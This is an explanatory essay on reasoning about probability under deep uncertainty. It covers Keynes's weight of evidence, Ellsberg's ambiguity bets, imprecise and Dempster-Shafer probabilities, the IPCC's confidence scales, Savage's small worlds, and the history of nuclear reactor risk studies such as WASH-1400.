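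Keynes went further and held that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. Suppose one generalisation rests on many experiments, another on fewer experiments with more carefully varied conditions, and a third has a wider scope than either. He thought the question of which is most probable had no answer. He compared this to judging how alike books are. A book in blue morocco leather and a book in red calfskin both resemble a book in red morocco, the first in its leather and the second in its colour, but neither has to be more like it than the other.

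Keynes's most familiar example is a person setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. He thought the walker could reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and "waste no time on the debate".

### Weight of evidence

Someone who does have a number may still want to know how much evidence it rests on. Keynes called this the weight of an argument and illustrated it with two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the weight is greater for the first urn.

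More relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always increases the weight. If someone draws 100 balls from the second urn, putting each one back, and 50 are white, the probability that the next is white is still 1/2, but it now rests on much more evidence. Weight also affects how much people should change an estimate when they see new evidence. Ten white balls in a row should raise the estimate for the second urn but not change it for the first. The analyst who had to decide whether to count the prior for the dam's gate as 20 trials or 200 was making a similar decision about weight.

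Weight therefore concerns the evidence behind an estimate, not what the estimate means. Keynes insisted that an argument with more weight is not "more likely to be right", because each probability correctly describes its own evidence. He was unsure whether weight had much practical importance. He thought it plausible that people should consider it when choosing what to do, but he struggled to think of a clear example and knew of no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence and act.

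### Ramsey's objection and Keynes's later view

Frank Ramsey objected in *Truth and Probability* that he did not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. He suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about them. The relation should be easiest to see between very simple statements, yet nobody can say how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue".

The objection is strong because Keynes had no definition with which to answer it. He allowed that people can fail to see a probability through lack of skill, but he also held that probability depends on what human minds can grasp. When he reviewed Ramsey's collected papers in 1931, he largely gave way and accepted that degrees of belief are part of human psychology rather than formal logic. This didn't settle whether every belief has a number, because Ramsey measured beliefs by people's choices, and those choices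 might not fit any single number.

Keynes still thought that some things cannot be calculated. In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his economic theory, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense and that the weather is only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time, and wrote that "we simply do not know".

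In the next sentence he admitted that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that current prices reflect what is known, and copy everyone else. He thought these habits had such weak foundations that expectations could change suddenly and violently. People may still be able to rank probabilities they cannot calculate. In 1937, for example, anyone could see that a European war within two years was no more probable than one within twenty.

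### Ellsberg's bets

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, looked for choices that no set of probabilities could explain. Suppose someone can win $100 by correctly predicting the colour of a ball drawn from one of Keynes's two urns. Many people prefer the half-and-half urn to the unknown one, whether they are betting on white or on black. If their choices reveal their probabilities, they think white and black each have a less than even chance of being drawn from the unknown urn. But one of the two must be drawn, so the probabilities have to add up to 1.

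Another version, which the teaching website EconPort describes, uses only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose A over B, and D over C. The first choice suggests that they think red is more probable than black. Yellow wins under both C and D, so the second choice should depend only on red and black. That choice suggests that they think black is more probable than red.

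In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. But he considered the choices deliberate and orderly, and said that a simple rule could describe them. He called the quality people were avoiding "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of their information, and is close to a lack of weight in Keynes's sense. Keynes had struggled to find a clear case where weight affects a decision, but he could have found one by asking people which of his own urns they would rather bet on.

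### Ranges of probability

Later theorists described this kind of caution with ranges instead of single numbers, an approach they called imprecise probability. De Finetti had asked for one price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet, but the newer theories allow a buying price and a separate selling price. Ann might pay up to £30 for a ticket worth £100 if her boxer wins, but refuse to sell such a ticket for less than £50. Her lower probability is then 30% and her upper probability is 50%, and she does not trade at prices in between. Nobody can trap her into a sure loss as long as all her offers are acceptable under at least one coherent set of probabilities.

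This fits Keynes's view of underwriters, because someone who names a premium has revealed only one end of a range. It also distinguishes his two urns. The first has a probability of exactly 1/2, while a cautious person who knows nothing about the mixture in the second might give a range from almost 0 to almost 1. But if Ann cannot say why her probability should be 40%, she may also be unable to say why the lower end of her range should be 30% and not 28%.

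The theory of belief and plausibility, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also uses two numbers. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could show anything.

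- Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6.
- Two sides definitely have none, so the plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.
- The gap between the two, 3/6, is the share of the die that the person has not seen.

Lohn notes that someone who has to name a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. That answer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, the probability is 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12. The person has no evidence to favour either assumption, but the true chance must lie between 1/6 and 4/6 whatever is on the hidden sides.

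However, the two numbers are not always limits on a probability, especially when someone combines conflicting evidence. In another of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There is a 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable, a 0.15 chance that only Miss Scarlett is, and a 0.05 chance that neither is. The remaining 0.6 is for the impossible case in which both are right. Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the rest, giving a belief of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 that Mustard is guilty. An alternative, Yager's rule, counts the 0.6 as ignorance and leaves the belief at 0.2. Lohn acknowledges that getting such different answers from the same testimony is an important shortcoming of the approach.

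Lohn wanted to improve discussion of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. He took the figure of 25% that one group of worried forecasters gave for human extinction by 2100, and showed that it could describe quite different states of evidence. An expert might have evidence of strength 0.25 for extinction and 0.75 against, with no ignorance. Or the strengths might be only 0.001 and 0.003, with everything else unknown. The ratio of one to three gives a probability of 25% in both cases, but the plausibility is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second. He recommends asking experts separately about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and against one. The answers could be informative, but they would still be judgment-based estimates, because nobody can count the evidence about extinction the way the person with the die can count its sides.

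### Does every choice imply odds?

The main objection to withholding a number is that the walker still has to decide whether to take the umbrella, and the town council whether to repair its dam. Suppose the dam's failure would cost £2 billion, and a yearly repair would remove the risk completely. If the council pays £200,000 for the repair, it is acting as though the chance of failure were at least 1 in 10,000 (£200,000 divided by £2 billion), and it might as well state that estimate openly.

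A range is often enough to make the decision, though. If the council thinks the risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, the repair is worth between £100,000 and £400,000 a year. The council should pay if the repair costs £50,000 and refuse if it costs £1 million.

An objector could raise the price a little at a time until the council stopped paying, but the stopping price might not reveal a single probability. In Ellsberg's bets, a cautious person might pay at most $40 for a $100 bet on white from the unknown urn, and at most $40 for the same bet on black. Those prices imply a probability of 40% for each colour, but her probabilities for the two colours should add up to 100%. A choice reveals something about how a person weighs a particular bet, but not necessarily one probability that explains all her other choices.

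The drawback of using a range is that it leaves some options unranked. At £200,000, the repair is worthwhile if the risk is 1 in 5,000 and a waste of money if it is 1 in 20,000. If the council were indifferent between repairing and doing nothing, a £10,000 discount would make repairing the better choice. With this range, the two options remain unranked even after the discount, although everyone prefers the cheaper repair to the dearer one.

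The council can add a rule that ranks every option. Under the worst-case rule, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided axioms in 1989, people judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. This explains why people usually choose A over B and D over C in Ellsberg's single urn. In the worst case, A is worth $33 on average and B nothing, while D is worth $67 and C $33. For the dam, the rule would justify paying up to £400,000 a year, as if the council were sure of the highest figure in its range, so how someone chose that figure matters more than the range itself.

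Caution can also mean missing a certain gain. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets that can be applied to the unknown urn. The first bet loses $10 if the ball is white and wins $15 if it is black, and the second does the reverse. Together they pay $5 whichever ball is drawn. But someone who considers them one at a time, and judges each by the worst possible mixture of balls, will turn down both. She can avoid this if she knows that both offers are coming and considers them together. If she doesn't know about the second offer, she has a reasonable excuse for refusing the first.

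Withholding a single number is therefore easiest to defend when every probability in the range supports the same decision, or when someone can easily narrow the range before deciding. It is much harder to defend when the range includes the break-even point and the council has to act today. The council can still decline to give a number, but it should explain how it reached its decision.

### The climate panel's two scales

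The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has officially adopted something like weight. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales. The likelihood scale turns probabilities into words, whether they come from statistics, models or experts. For example, "likely" means 66–100% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Authors were not to interpret confidence as a probability.

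The panel's estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled show why a second scale is useful. Its reports of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013 all gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, although the research behind it had grown enormously. Confidence is broader than Keynes's weight because it also includes agreement, so a new study that contradicts the others would add weight but could reduce confidence.

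Mastrandrea and colleagues also told authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Doing so would have meant treating Keynes's two urns as the same. When evidence was limited and agreement was low, authors were to describe both in words without assigning a confidence level.

Even the panel's own experts have trouble separating confidence from likelihood. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked contributors to the next round of reports what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges, with both ends closer to 50%. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official 66–100%, but only 18% did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely",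 the shares within the official range were 42% and 20%.

Widening a range when the evidence is weaker is sensible in itself, as a theory of imprecise probability would suggest. But the official scale already fixes the range for each term, so these experts were using confidence to change the probability. Ordinary readers, who have less practice with the terms, may well do the same.

Kause and colleagues also asked the experts to assign confidence levels to combinations of evidence and agreement, and gave them the option of not assigning one. Only 12% chose that option for low evidence with low agreement, where the guidance called for no confidence level.

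## Does Savage's theory of subjective probability apply outside small, well-defined problems?

Ellsberg designed his bets to test the axioms of the American statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the best-known case for giving every event a probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) proved that anyone whose preferences obey these axioms acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and chose the act with the highest expected utility. But he thought nobody could apply the theory to life as a whole, and he never found a reliable test for when a simplified problem is good enough.

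### The omelette

Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state describes everything relevant about the world. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl.

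| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Suppose he values a six-egg omelette at 100, a five-egg omelette at 80 and no omelette at 0. Washing the saucer costs him 5, and he doesn't mind wasting a single egg. If p is his probability that the egg is good, the bowl has an expected utility of 100p, throwing the egg away has 80, and the saucer has

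95p + 75(1 − p) = 75 + 20p

The saucer is therefore the best choice if p is between 1/4 and 15/16.

Savage worked in the opposite direction, from preferences to probabilities and utilities. The man's choice of the saucer gives only a range for p, even if we already know his utilities. As Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out, preferences usually leave the numbers undetermined when there are only finitely many events. Savage therefore assumed that the person has preferences among a vast range of acts, most of them imaginary, and that they obey seven axioms:

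1. She can rank all the acts, and if she does not prefer f to g, or g to h, she does not prefer f to h.
2. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states.
3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she still does after learning that some event has happened.
4. Her choice of which event to stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
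5. She prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing what either act leads to in any one of them would not alter her preference.
7. A stronger version of axiom 2 covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Axiom 2 comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next presidential election matters. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily. Yet many people violate it when they choose between bets on Ellsberg's single urn.

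Axiom 1's requirement that a person rank every option is more doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it is more compelling when all the options are investment portfolios than when someone must compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty.

To see how the axioms produce a number, suppose someone is holding an egg and can win a dollar by betting that it is good. She would rather bet on the egg than on getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin (probability 3/4), but she would rather bet on getting at least one head in three tosses (probability 7/8) than on the egg. Her probability that the egg is good is therefore between 3/4 and 7/8, and comparisons with longer series of tosses can narrow the range as far as anyone likes.

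Savage admitted that real people cannot state their probabilities as precisely as his axioms imply. According to the axioms, he could give his probability of a Democrat winning the next presidential election to any number of decimal places, but he knew he could give it only roughly. He mainly wanted the axioms to "police my own decisions for consistency", but they do not determine how to repair an inconsistency. He imagined someone who thinks all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. If the results are equally probable, the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so one of these opinions has to change. Most people would keep the equal probabilities, but the theory does not require them to.

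### Two proverbs

Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", meaning that a person considers in advance everything that might happen and chooses one plan that covers it all. He contrasted this with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, his approach would require a person to compare every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one today. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because it is far beyond human ability, even for planning a picnic or playing a game of chess.

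Savage's compromise was to take up one decision problem at a time, but to think ahead before acting within that problem. He called the simplified problem a small world and the full one the grand world. A small world leaves out some distinctions between states. If one egg in a dozen is brown, a person who cares only about that egg needs two states, good and rotten. Each stands for 2,048 states of the full dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten.

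A small world also simplifies consequences, treating as certain results what are gambles in the grand world. In another of Savage's examples, a man called Jones chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of each choice depends on events the small world leaves out. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money.

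Savage could not give rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. *Radical Uncertainty*, by John Kay and Mervyn King, criticises the wide use of this axiomatic approach in economics and finance. In a reply, *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes the two proverbs to explain how his father framed the issue.

### When the frame changes the probability

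Leaving something out of a small world can make a person's preferences imply the wrong probability. Suppose Ruth owns an ice-cream shop, and a hardware store is raffling a weekend's free use of a generator. One ticket wins if a storm hits the town on Friday night, and another wins if it does not. Ruth puts the chance of a storm at 20% and expects half of such storms to cut off the power. The generator would be worth £1,100 to her in a power cut, because it would save her stock, but only £100 otherwise. Suppose also that every pound matters equally to her.

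| What happens | Ruth's probability | Worth of the generator | Probability × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, and the power fails | 10% | £1,100 | £110 |
| Storm, but the power stays on | 10% | £100 | £10 |
| No storm | 80% | £100 | £80 |

The storm ticket is worth £120 to Ruth and the other ticket £80, so she chooses the storm ticket. An observer who has not thought about the power supply uses a small world with two states, storm and no storm, and two consequences, a generator and nothing. He concludes that she thinks a storm is more likely than not. To get a figure, he offers her a ticket that wins the generator if a ball drawn from a drum of 100 has a number from 1 to 60. The generator is worth £200 to her on average, so this ticket is also worth £120, and she is indifferent between it and the storm ticket. The observer therefore puts her probability of a storm at 60%. If he adds the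 power supply to his states and counts the stock she saves as part of the consequences, her preferences imply 20%.

Ruth has not broken any axiom, even in the observer's small world, where her probabilities of 60% and 40% add up to 100%. Savage worked out in general how such a figure goes wrong:

implied probability of an event = its probability × (average worth of the prize if the event happens / average worth of the prize overall)

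The generator is worth £600 on average if there is a storm, so the formula gives 20% × 600/200 = 60%.

Savage called a small world a "pseudo-microcosm" if it satisfies all the axioms, and a "microcosm" if it also gives the right probabilities. His condition for a microcosm is that the average difference in worth between any two consequences is the same in every small-world state. The generator fails this test because having it rather than nothing is worth £600 in a storm and £100 otherwise. A £50 cash prize would pass if the money were equally useful to Ruth with or without a storm, and she would then choose the ticket that wins if there is no storm.

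Savage also proved, to his surprise, that the utilities remain correct even when the probabilities are wrong. The observer's 60% multiplied by the generator's average worth of £200 gives £120, which is what the storm ticket is worth to Ruth. He can therefore safely use the 60% to predict which generator tickets she will choose, but it would mislead anyone who took it as her forecast of the weather and used it to decide whether to cancel a concert.

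Savage was careful about this in his own examples. When he imagined offering a dollar to someone who could correctly name a good egg, he also promised to replace all her eggs with good ones whatever happened, so she would have no other reason to care which were good. He thought people were unlikely to be misled often. The numbers drawn in a lottery, for example, do not normally affect how much a car is worth to the winner. But he found no way to check his condition without knowing far more about the grand world than anyone does, and he called this "ground for caution".

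One remedy is to describe the consequences in more detail. Savage considered someone choosing between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. Her preference may reverse if she learns that the picnic will not be near water, which seems to break axiom 3. He answered that the real consequence is swimming with friends, not owning the suit.

This creates another problem, because Savage's proof assumes that any consequence could occur in any state. Gaifman and Liu object that the man with the omelette would then have to imagine making a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one, and rank this miracle alongside real possibilities. They prove that, for acts with finitely many consequences, it is enough to assume that there are two consequences, one better than the other, that could each occur in every state. Even two such consequences can be hard to find in practice,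 as Ruth's generator shows.

### Shafer, Binmore and Joyce

Glenn Shafer, one of the two developers of the theory of belief and plausibility, argued that people construct their small worlds rather than find them ready-made. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. In Shafer's view, the analogy is sometimes convincing, but sometimes another argument is better. The analogy fails in the observer's analysis of Ruth because a gambler's winnings are normally worth the same whichever number comes up.

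The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that many economists treat Savage's axioms as the rational way to make every decision, although the axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can bet consistently on probabilities quite different from the wheel's. Scientists sometimes prefer accuracy to consistency. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own field.

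Binmore also asks where the prior comes from. On his reading of Savage, a person should imagine every possible course of events and ask what she would believe after each. These snap judgments will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to the ones she trusts most. Savage did something similar himself. When the economist Maurice Allais put a set of choices to him in Paris, his answers were inconsistent, and he revised them. Once the person has finished adjusting, all her beliefs follow from a single prior, and Bayes' theorem is only a way of keeping track of them.

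This works only if she has considered everything she might learn. Binmore gives the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of an event people had not adequately explored in advance. After a surprise like that, it would be foolish to keep updating the old prior without rethinking it. He proposes that she keep her old probabilities for the events she had already considered and give each new event a lower and an upper probability, as in theories of imprecise probability.

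Binmore makes Savage sound more restrictive than he was. He quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. Savage used those words about planning a whole life in advance, and in the same passage he defended "Look before you leap" as the right principle to study. His small worlds also included ordinary decisions such as buying a car, where much is uncertain. But Binmore is right that Savage's proof does not support a prior over possibilities that nobody has thought of. Binmore does not object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar ones have worked well in similar problems, so his criticism would not apply to much of what actuaries do.

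The philosopher James Joyce is more favourable to small-world judgments. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he criticised David Lewis's version of decision theory for failing to apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. Joyce regards a small-world judgment as an estimate of what the person would conclude if she could think the whole problem through, so acting on that judgment can be reasonable even though it is incomplete.

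This is a good answer to anyone who would reject small-world judgments altogether, because people have no other kind, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate. An actuary can compare a class rate with next year's claims, but nobody can compare a small-world estimate with a grand-world one, because nobody can think through the whole grand world. A person can only enlarge the small world a little and see whether her estimate changes. Asking about the power supply moved Ruth's implied probability from 60% to 20%, and a further question might have moved it again.

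### An engineer's probability for the dam

Savage's theorem therefore supports a judgment-based estimate only within the frame the expert has chosen. Suppose an engineer at the dam gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure from a flood and the same chance of failure from an earthquake. If we ignore the tiny chance of both, she must give a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure from one or the other to be consistent. If she has never thought of internal erosion, her figures are still consistent, but her estimate for the dam as a whole is too low.

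Betting would not fix this, and it could distort her answer in the same way as Ruth's. Suppose the engineer lives below the dam and believes it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing this year. If £100 would be worth half as much to her after a failure, her bets would imply a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The council can avoid this distortion by asking for her probability directly, but she could still leave out erosion. It would do better to ask each engineer which causes of failure she considered, then show all five the combined list and have them reconsider their figures.

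## How did engineers estimate accidents that had never happened?

In the 1950s nuclear engineers had no reactor disasters to count, and nobody had drawn up a full list of the ways one could happen. The US Congress was deciding whether the government should share the cost of an accident with the owners of nuclear plants, and it wanted to know how large that cost could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated this for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The resulting 1957 report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, covers the worst possible accident at a typical reactor. In it, the cooling water escapes, the emergency cooling fails, and the containment building fails to keep the radioactive material in. According to a later summary in Time, such an accident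 could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage.

The Brookhaven researchers did not calculate how likely such an accident was. They had little data, since no American commercial plant was running yet. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the Commission relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

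In the mid-1960s the Commission tried to replace this judgment with a calculation. One contractor used the short operating record and concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from once in 100 million reactor-years to once in 10 quadrillion. Even at the higher rate, a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish them.

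### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation by then, published their *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a type of engineering analysis that lists accident sequences and calculates their probabilities and consequences.

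Rasmussen's team had no record of such accidents to work from, so they broke each rare event into more common ones. Probably nobody has ever tossed fifty heads in a row, but we can calculate that the chance is about 1 in a quadrillion because a fair coin lands heads half the time. In a reactor, the more common events are failures of pumps, valves and switches, which happen often enough for engineers to count.

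The team combined these counts with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, and works forward. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and each path is one possible accident. A fault tree works back from a failure, such as emergency water not reaching the core. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. Rasmussen's team had planned to use only fault trees, but found that they were better at showing how one system could fail than how several systems affected each other.

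Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each fails to start 1 time in 100. The fault tree joins the two failures with an "and", because the system fails only if both pumps do. If the failures are independent, the chance is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But both pumps may draw power from the same cable, or the same mechanic may have left both valves shut. Suppose something of this sort disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000. The tree then needs an "or", because the system fails if the shared cause occurs or if the pumps happen to fail separately. The chance becomes

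1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 11/10,000

That is eleven times as high. A third pump would hardly help, because it would reduce the chance of all the pumps failing separately to 1 in a million but leave the chance of the shared cause at 1 in 1,000.

The analyst then enters this result in the event tree. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts whenever the pumps fail after a break, the core melts by this path about 1.1 times in a million reactor-years. An analyst who had overlooked the cable would have calculated one melt in 10 million reactor-years.

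Real analysts made this mistake on a much larger scale. Around 1970, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the Commission's staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at about 1 in 1,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, despite its spare relays. Rasmussen's team knew that earlier calculations had produced unbelievably small numbers and regarded failures with a shared cause as the most uncertain part of their work.

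### The core-melt figure

The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Once the United States had 100 reactors, the chance of a meltdown at one of them would be about 1 in 200 a year. Wellock writes that this estimate ended regulators' expectation of a figure like "one in a million". But most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. The team put the chance of an accident that quickly killed ten or more people at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, or fewer than 1 in 100 core melts. Apparently minor events, such as small leaks, human errors and failures with a shared cause, contributed the most to the risk, more than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on.

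The component data covered failures of pumps, pipes and valves, and mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Much of it came from outside the nuclear industry, and the team compared some of it with nuclear plant records. The team also reported that its calculated failure rates for whole systems agreed closely with experience wherever anyone had measured them. That is good evidence for those systems, but nobody could make the same comparison for a core melt. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one, which was almost as likely at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (a 99% chance) as at one in a million (99.98%).

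The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, which would put the core-melt rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. It left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. It had studied only two reactors in detail, one in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors.

### The Lewis review

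The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the regulator asked the physicist Harold Lewis to chair a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They considered the data often thin, the treatment of shared causes inadequate and some of the statistics wrong. They thought a factor of 5 was too small but did not propose another.

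Their clearest example concerned control rods, which slide into the core to shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion, and the team used this as its lower limit. For the upper limit, it assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1 in 100 chance that all of them do, which gives 1 in a million. It then multiplied the two limits and took the square root, giving an estimate of 1 in a billion.

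Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower limit absurd and saw no reason to think the true value lay midway between the limits on a scale of powers of ten. An ordinary average of the limits is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's answer.

Lewis and colleagues were much less troubled by the use of judgment. They said Rasmussen's team could have drawn no numerical conclusions about failure rates without it, and that the odds on racehorses are also opinions, yet agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. The comparison is a little generous, because people who set odds see the results of thousands of races, while an engineer may never learn whether a figure for a rare failure was right. Rasmussen's team used engineers' judgments only for some of the steps leading to a core melt, usually steps of a kind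 the engineers knew well, and did not guess the probability of the melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues advised extra caution about steps for which there was no experience, such as the bursting of a reactor vessel. Later reactor studies used formal procedures to collect expert judgments.

The figure of 1 in 20,000 was therefore a model-based estimate, but many of the model's inputs were frequencies and others were judgments. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

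In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Wellock calls this a partial rejection. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident, which combined a small leak with human error, and regulators began to use its findings.

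The accident is also some evidence about the rate. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors by 1978. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5% if the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 7% if it was 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range. The accident was therefore nearly five times as likely at the higher rate, though one accident cannot establish the rate.

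### Kaplan and Garrick's triplets

Rasmussen's team had defined risk as an event's frequency multiplied by its consequences. By that definition, an accident that kills one person every year is the same risk as one that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years. The team acknowledged that the public does not see them as equal. Kaplan and Garrick thought the definition was misleading. In their 1981 paper, they argued that analyzing risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the complete set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

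The table shows such a set for an invented power plant. The last column adds up the likelihoods from the bottom.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Damage | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 100 | £1 million | about 1 in 90 |
| Fire in the pump room | 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | about 1 in 950 |
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | £5 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

Multiplying each chance by its damage and adding the results gives an average loss of £280,000 a year. A plant certain to lose £280,000 every year would have the same average, but its owner would never face a bill for £5 billion. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to plot the last two columns as a curve, which keeps the information lost in averaging.

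For the same reason, they rejected the idea that a risk can be acceptable or unacceptable in itself. People accept a risk to get some benefit, and they should refuse even a small risk if they can get the same benefit more safely at little cost.

### Putting a probability on a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick found that whenever an analyst presented a risk curve, somebody would ask how confident the analyst was in it. Lewis and colleagues' main complaint about the reactor study also concerned this confidence. But if the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence, the question seems to be how confident the analyst is in their own confidence, which is hard to make sense of.

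Their solution relied on distinguishing "frequency", the result of repeated trials, from "probability", a state of knowledge. To show how much a state of knowledge depends on the observer, they used the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching for his letters carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

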